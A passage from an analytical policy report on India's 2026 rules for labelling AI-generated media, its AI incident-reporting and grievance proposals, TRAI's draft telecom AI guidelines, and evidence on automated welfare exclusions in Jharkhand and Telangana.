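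A watermark also cannot show how much of a work AI produced. Anthropic began watermarking text from its Claude models in 2026, and MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* reports complaints that the mark can appear on text that a person wrote and only asked Claude to edit. India's rules avoid this problem because they do not cover text.

### From draft to binding rules

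The IT Rules of 2021 list what online intermediaries, such as social networks and video platforms, must do to keep their legal immunity for what users post. MeitY chose to put labelling requirements in these rules instead of in a new law.

The October draft covered any information that a computer had created or altered so that it reasonably appeared authentic. It required a visible label over at least 10% of the display, or an audible one during the first 10% of a recording. On a vertical phone video 1,920 pixels high, a full-width label would have been at least 192 pixels high.

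The ministry dropped the 10% rule and narrowed the definition. The final text, quoted in Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, defines "synthetically generated information" as realistic audio or visual material that people are likely to perceive as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". According to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, the ministry excluded routine editing, document preparation and accessibility tools after objections to the draft. The definition does not depend on the technology used, so a convincing fake made by hand in an image editor can count.

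Services that offer tools for making such material must label it prominently and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier for the tool. They must not enable anyone to remove or suppress these marks. They must also use technical measures to stop users from making some kinds of content at all, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and false documents.

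Platforms with more than five million registered users in India have additional duties. Before publishing a post, they must ask the uploader whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic. The technical check matters because uploaders can answer falsely, as can someone filling in the consent field of an Aadhaar request. All intermediaries must also remind users of the rules every three months, according to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026* (2026).

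The identifier makes content only partly traceable because it identifies the tool used, so an investigator who wants a person's name still needs the company's account records. This is a sensible retreat from the subcommittee's idea of immutable identities for everyone involved. The rules also contain no licensing scheme for people who make AI content, an idea that Outlook India's *Parliamentary Panel Recommends Licensing And Labelling For AI-Generated Content* attributes to a parliamentary committee.

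The main penalty for breaking the IT Rules is losing immunity from liability for users' content. But the drafting committee thought this immunity probably did not cover many AI systems that generate content. If the committee was right, the penalty threatens a social network much more than a company that only runs an image generator. A person running a downloaded model on their own computer may not use an intermediary until they post the result.

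The same amendment shortened the deadlines for removing content and answering complaints, as I4C's *IT Act & Rules* sets out:

| What the platform receives | Earlier limit | Limit since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court or government order to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual content or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Complaint seeking removal of certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
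| Other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) points out that the shorter removal deadlines apply to all content, whether or not AI made it. A measure that began as a labelling rule therefore also changed how quickly the state can have an ordinary post taken down.

Several smaller changes followed. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), issued on 26 February, corrected a legal reference that had cited the code of criminal procedure without the penal code. In March the ministry drafted a further amendment, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Second Amendment Rules* (2026), and asked for comments. IndiaLaw's *Tightening the Safe Harbour* describes it as promulgated, though the March text had blanks for its number and date. In May the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued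 a notification under the removal provision about notices to intermediaries concerning unlawful information.

The best-documented court case is a public-interest petition in the Gujarat High Court that raised concerns about AI-generated content on social media and asked for more regulation of deepfakes. The central government asked to have the case moved to the Supreme Court, which stayed the Gujarat proceedings in September 2026 (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake, AI*). The stay leaves the labelling duties in force.

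### How often viewers see a label

Tests from 2025 suggest that a mark added by an AI tool is unlikely to reach the viewer. That October, The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, with a C2PA manifest attached, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where they had to click to find it.

That test used only one video. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, ran a larger one the same autumn, with 516 posts of AI-generated images and video across several major platforms. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Part of the problem starts when the content is generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators in a 2025 paper and found that only 38% had adequate watermarking.

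These tests predate India's rules, so they give a baseline but can't show whether the rules work. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Indian accounts since February 2026. A researcher with modest resources could run one by posting a few hundred marked images from Indian accounts, counting the labels, and repeating the exercise every quarter.

IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that the government had approved 13 responsible-AI projects for deepfake detection, including real-time detection of faked voices, and held 6,650 cyber-security workshops for more than 1.137 million people. These official figures don't measure how many synthetic posts carry a label, or how many platforms the ministry has penalised for leaving one out.

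The detection projects matter because a platform that receives an unmarked file can only guess whether it is synthetic. Suppose a platform gets 10 million uploads a day, of which 5% are synthetic, and its detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of real ones. It will correctly label 475,000 uploads and wrongly label 190,000 real ones, so nearly three labels in ten will be false. The wrongly labelled uploads could include real footage of a riot or a police beating. The platform can require stronger evidence before labelling, but then it will miss more fakes.

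A second problem is that people may assume unlabelled content is trustworthy, as participants warned in a 2026 workshop summarised in Digital Watch's *Information Quality and Integrity* (2026). This danger could grow as labelling improves, because viewers who see labels on most of the fakes they come across have more reason to believe the unlabelled ones.

The European Union faces similar difficulties, and in May the European Commission (2026) published a study that assesses marking methods against the AI Act's criteria, which include robustness, reliability and interoperability. India's rules require "permanent" metadata but set no test of permanence, such as whether a mark must survive a screenshot or an ordinary upload. Without such a test, a company can comply by adding a mark that disappears the first time someone shares the file.

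### Deepfake harm, speech and anonymity

The government's case starts with actual harms. The drafting committee cited child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and said that deepfakes harm women most. In August 2026 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the lower house of Parliament that clear labels and traceable metadata would help users recognise synthetic material and prevent deception, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). He also listed synthetic text as a threat, although the labelling duty does not cover it.

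Labels address deception, but they do much less for a woman whose face someone has put into pornography. Iqubbal (2025), in *Building Trust in Synthetic Media Through Responsible AI Governance*, argues that she may suffer shame and distress even if the video carries a disclaimer, and that thousands of people may see it before anyone removes it. The two-hour removal deadline matters far more to her than the label, provided she can successfully file a complaint.

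The three-hour deadline is harder to defend. Chambers and Partners' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* raises concerns about due process, free expression and whether platforms can comply. A platform that gets a government order at midnight has until three in the morning to decide whether a post is unlawful. It risks losing its immunity if it refuses to remove the post, so the safest course is to delete it. That may be tolerable for intimate images, where delay does great harm and the content is usually easy to recognise. Political satire is harder to judge, and the person ordering its removal may work for the government it mocks. The rules could have kept the short deadline for intimate images and allowed more time for disputed speech.

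The other main objection is the loss of anonymity. Iqubbal notes that survivors of domestic violence and LGBTQ+ people in hostile surroundings rely on anonymity, and argues that broad tracking treats every user as a potential offender. According to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, the C2PA specifications allow the redaction of some sensitive metadata and call for creators to be able to opt in, but companies could override these safeguards in practice. India chose an identifier for the tool, which reduces the risk, but the company running the tool may still be able to match the identifier to an account. The amendment also requires services to warn users that an offender's identity may be disclosed to the victim, in accordance with law. A victim needs that name to sue, but an abuser could pose as a victim to find someone. Requiring a judge to approve each disclosure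 would help to distinguish the two.

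## Risk classification, incident reports and grievance redressal

The labelling rules address one kind of AI harm. The drafting committee wanted evidence about other harms before any rules were written for them. It proposed a national record of AI incidents, a risk classification based on real cases, and complaint channels for people harmed by AI systems. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have put the record or the classification into operation. The telecom sector has gone furthest, with an official format for incident reports and draft sector-wide guidelines.

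### Six kinds of harm

MeitY's guidelines sort the risks of AI into six categories:

| Category | The committee's examples |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data, attacks using AI tools |
| Bias and discrimination | An employment decision based on inaccurate data |
| Transparency failures | Developing a system with personal data without the person's consent |
| Systemic risks | Disruption of AI supply through market concentration or geopolitical instability |
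| Loss of control | AI systems that disrupt public order and safety |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons |

The committee raised a separate concern about vulnerable groups. It cited the harm that deepfakes do to women and worried that recommendation engines put engagement ahead of children's well-being. It thought India could lead in techno-legal tools for child safety but did not propose a specific one.

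The guidelines' risk classification lists types of harm without tiers or thresholds. A hospital cannot use it to tell whether its scan-reading software needs an outside audit, because bias, one of the listed harms, could occur in both that software and a music recommender. The European Union's AI Act instead sets legal tiers based largely on what a system does, so a European firm can look up its duties. The Act bans a few practices, places strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots.

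The committee postponed the Indian classification because it wanted one that reflected the country's social, economic and cultural conditions. This is a good reason to wait, because a scheme copied from Europe could easily overlook caste, for example, or the way surnames can act as a proxy for it in a lending model.

But the committee's action plan lists the classification as a short-term task and a working incident database as a medium-term one, so the classification was due before most of the evidence for it would be available. No Indian authority appears to have issued a cross-sector classification by early December 2026. Officials could publish a provisional one based on expert judgement and court cases, then revise it as incident reports come in.

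### How the incident database would work

Under the committee's proposal, if a bank updated its lending model and the new version started rejecting nearly everyone from certain postcodes, the bank would report this to a local database run by its regulator or another authorised body. The report would follow a standard schema, a fixed set of fields and categories. A national system would then collect matching records from the local databases, such as every case in which a software update led to wrongful refusals.

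If analysts found the same fault at insurers and phone companies, policymakers could issue a warning or put such updates in a higher risk class. Individuals could also file reports. The committee wanted organisations to be able to report their own incidents confidentially and without the threat of penalties.

The common schema matters because a search for "model error" will miss a fault that a company reported as "software failure". *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) finds this problem in the two best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which differ in structure and level of detail.

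The guidelines are also somewhat unclear about what to report. The main text uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI incident leads to harm, while the glossary includes malfunctions that only might cause harm. If the bank caught the faulty update before it had refused anyone, the event would be an incident only under the glossary's definition. This wider definition would be more useful, because near misses reveal faults while they are still easy to fix.

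Existing Indian law would probably not require the bank to report the fault as an AI failure. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined the telecom, cybersecurity and data protection rules and found that they cover security and data breaches but not biased or deteriorating AI systems. One of their examples is a model that steers mobile signals towards users. If engineers train and test it only on data from users along one diagonal path through an area, it will seem to work perfectly while giving everyone else poor service. No reporting duty applies, because nobody has hacked the network or leaked any data.

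Agarwal, a telecom department official, also sat on the drafting committee, but the paper gives his personal views. He and Nene go further than the committee by recommending mandatory reporting of high-risk failures. They argue that operators hesitate to disclose faults for commercial reasons and that existing databases miss many incidents because no law requires reports.

They are probably right about serious failures. The most candid companies would file the most reports in a voluntary database, so a bank with thirty reports might be safer than one with two. Even if companies reported every incident, readers couldn't calculate a failure rate unless companies also disclosed how many decisions their systems made.

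Another problem with promising confidentiality is that if the bank reports wrongly refusing 4,000 applicants, the guidelines do not require anyone to tell them. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), which Ravindran heads at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposes a fuller process in *AI Incident Reporting*, with separate stages for notification, response and resolution after the initial report and assessment. A notification stage could at least let the applicants know that they have grounds to complain.

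### A standard without a database

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the telecom department's standards body, has written a schema for reporting AI incidents in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, the draft asked for the AI application involved, the cause, the location, the affected sector and the severity of the harm. Like the drafting committee, the Centre emphasised learning over punishment. It also planned to extend the schema to other sectors and promote it through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU is studying a related schema for cable networks, according to its *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks*.

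Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom* reports that the Centre's Syed Tausif Abbas presented the schema as a voluntary standard at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In April the Department of Telecommunications (2026) notified the schema under the Telecommunications Act. The notice gives it official standing but does not set up a database, appoint anyone to run one or order companies to file reports. Neither a national nor a telecom AI incident database appears to have been operating by early December 2026.

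### The telecom regulator's draft

On 30 October 2026 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on AI for phone companies and network operators. TRAI intends the draft to implement the national guidelines in its sector, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) describes the main duties. Each company would adopt an AI policy approved by its board and classify its systems as high, medium or low risk. The classification would depend on a system's importance to the network, its effect on operations and finances, and its potential effect on consumers. A designated officer would have to approve each system before use. A committee under a senior executive would oversee the systems, and the company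 would be responsible for the results even if it had bought the software.

Companies would also record and investigate every AI incident. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* reports that incidents would be graded critical, high, moderate or low. Companies would report those in the top two levels to TRAI, but the draft neither defines the levels nor sets a deadline for reporting. Two operators could therefore grade the same failure differently, and only one might have to report it.

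The three risk classes leave room for similar disagreement. Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, suggests that a system managing network traffic could be high-risk, while a chatbot for routine queries might fall into a lower class. Fraud detection is harder to place. Wrongly disconnecting one customer barely affects the network, but she may lose access to her bank account because the bank sends its one-time codes to her phone. In a September speech, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, raised the danger of fraud detection systems flagging legitimate customers and called for suitable thresholds and review mechanisms (The Pioneer, *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI*, 2026). The final guidelines should classify any system that can cut off a customer as high-risk.

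Little in the draft is techno-legal in the drafting committee's sense. The safeguards are mostly policies, approvals and committees, and an official would stop a bad system by refusing to sign off on it. This may suit the problem better than an automatic control, since nobody has written a test that software could apply to every telecom model. The draft also shows how much of the national approach still depends on ordinary administration.

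In 2023, TRAI recommended stronger powers over AI, with an independent statutory authority and legally binding duties for high-risk uses that directly affect people, according to Legal 500's summary. Comments on the 2026 draft were due on 27 November, but TRAI extended the deadline and still listed the consultation as open on 5 December.

### A right to complain, or a suggestion

The drafting committee wanted organisations that deploy AI to give people an easy way to report harm. MeitY's guidelines describe complaint channels that are visible, work in several languages and formats, and provide a response within a reasonable time. People should be able to use them without undue burden or fear of retaliation, and companies should use the complaints to improve their products.

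The committee also wanted these grievance channels kept separate from the incident database. People who complain, such as a woman whose loan application a model has rejected, need a decision about their own case. The database depends on companies reporting frankly what went wrong, and they may hold back if every report can become evidence in a dispute. TRAI's draft also separates the two, with one database for incidents and another for harm to users and its resolution. But complaints are often the first sign of a fault, and the guidelines provide no way for a series of similar complaints to become an incident report.

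The guidelines are inconsistent about whether companies must offer a complaint channel. One recommendation is to "mandate grievance redressal mechanisms with adequate feedback loops". But the practical guidance for industry only advises companies to create a complaint channel, and another passage gives grievance mechanisms as an example of a basic voluntary commitment for low-risk uses. The committee probably wanted regulators to make the channels compulsory eventually.

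Social networks and other online intermediaries must already have a grievance officer. A user who disagrees with the officer's decision has 30 days to appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel that aims to decide within another 30 days. Three such panels began work in 2023. They hear disputes with intermediaries, so they cannot help someone whose bank used a model to refuse them a loan. It is unsettled whether they cover AI image generators.

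Bank customers can complain to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman, whose offices received about 296,000 complaints in the year to March 2025. The published categories, such as loans and credit cards, do not separate out disputes that began with an automated decision. Phone customers complain to their operator and can then appeal within the company, under regulations that TRAI amended on 2 November 2026. People can complain about public services through the central government's CPGRAMS portal, where officials closed about 7 million grievances between 2022 and 2024, though closing a grievance does not necessarily mean that the problem was solved.

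### What happened at the ration shops

India has years of experience with automated refusals in welfare, mostly from before the current wave of AI. The public distribution system provides free or subsidised grain to around 800 million people through local ration shops. Many states require a household member to pass an Aadhaar check before the shop hands over the grain.

The best evidence on this requirement comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a randomised trial, conducted with the state government, in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. A lottery selected 87 of 132 sub-districts, where ration shops began to require biometric authentication in 2016. The other 45 temporarily kept the old procedure. The researchers then surveyed households about what they had received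 and compared the answers with government records of what had been supplied.

The check did not reduce leakage, which is grain the government supplies but households never get. The average household received about as much as before and spent slightly more time and money collecting it. But households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received 10% less.

The way dealers cheat helps explain the lack of savings. Taking fingerprints stops a dealer from claiming that a non-existent customer collected 25 kilograms, but he can still take a real customer's fingerprint for 25 kilograms and hand her 22.

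In 2017 the state began using the transaction records to reduce deliveries, subtracting the grain that each dealer should still have had in stock. Government spending on grain fell sharply, and so did leakage. But the researchers estimated that 22% of the reduction in spending in the areas that had started authentication early, and 34% in the others, came out of what beneficiaries received. Many dealers no longer had the grain that the records showed, and passed part of the shortfall on to their customers. This part of the study compares periods before and after the change, so it is weaker evidence than the lottery.

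The trial seriously weakens the claim that a digital check protects people simply because nobody can bypass it. It also partly supports the government's case, since most of the later reduction was in leakage. A state could try to keep those gains by checking dealers' actual stocks before phasing in the deductions.

Telangana, in southern India, used software to assess eligibility for benefits as well as to check identity. Its Samagra Vedika system links records from about 30 government databases to build a profile of each household, and flags those that appear too well off to qualify. Because departments often lack a shared identity number, the software estimates from names and addresses whether two records belong to the same person. In 2024 Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative group, reported that the family of Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, lost its subsidised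 food after the system confused him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

According to that investigation, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, many without notice. Some of these cancellations predate the system, so it cannot have caused them all. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards. Officials found 15,471 households eligible in the first 205,734 applications they reviewed, or 7.5%.

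That percentage may not hold for all the cancelled cards. It could be too high because people with a good case were more likely to apply, or too low because some eligible families had probably moved, died or given up. The confirmed cases alone include more than 15,000 households that went without food aid for years, and the state found them only after a court intervened.

The government emphasises savings. In April 2025 it reported cumulative savings of ₹3.48 trillion from direct benefit transfers, citing an assessment by the BlueKraft Digital Foundation. Food subsidies accounted for ₹1.85 trillion of this, a saving the government credited largely to Aadhaar-linked ration cards. In November 2024 the food ministry said that digitisation had removed 58 million fake cards.

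Removing duplicate and fraudulent cards frees grain for other people, but a savings figure based on cancelled cards also includes cards taken from eligible families. In Jharkhand, Muralidharan and his colleagues found that nearly nine in ten of the deleted cards they traced had belonged to real households, although some might have moved or ceased to qualify. To support its figure, the government would need to visit a random sample of the households it has removed and publish the share that were still eligible.

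### One refused claimant

A widow in Telangana might arrive at the ration shop and learn that her card no longer works because software has matched her late husband to a man who owns a car. Even if the dealer knows her and can see that she is poor, he cannot reactivate the card.

A ration shop may still sell grain to someone whose worn fingerprint fails the biometric check. Since 2017, the food ministry has instructed states not to refuse grain because a biometric check fails, and to let shops record such sales as exceptions. No similar exception applies to a cancelled ration card.

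Under the AI guidelines, she would first complain to the organisation that deployed the system, in this case the state government, whose civil supplies department can restore her card. But the guidelines don't specify which official should hear her, how soon, or whether she should get grain in the meantime. She also can't dispute the car unless she knows about it, and the committee asked for explanations only "to the extent technically feasible". An explanation would be easy here because the department could show her the vehicle record.

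She could also report the error to the incident database, if it existed. Her report might help analysts discover that the software confuses similar names, but the database's operators could not restore her ration. The Grievance Appellate Committee could not take her case because the state is not acting as an online intermediary. The company that supplied the matching software could correct the fault but not issue a ration card.

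A sector regulator would not step in either. The guidelines include an illustrative chart of the bodies that should handle grievances in their own fields. It covers finance, insurance, telecoms and health, among others, but omits the food ministry and the state food departments.

Her best route is through the National Food Security Act of 2013, which is unrelated to AI. It requires each state to have a grievance officer in every district, with an appeal to a State Food Commission. The Commission can fine an official up to ₹5,000 for failing, without reasonable cause, to provide the relief that the district officer recommended. But the Act gives the district officer authority over the distribution of grain to entitled people, and the department could argue that she is no longer entitled. She might then have to go to court, as the Telangana petitioners did.

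The state could avoid much of this by treating a match as a reason to investigate and continuing the widow's ration until an official has visited her home. Some car owners would get cheap grain for a few extra months, but the widow would still have food while the department checked whether she had a car.
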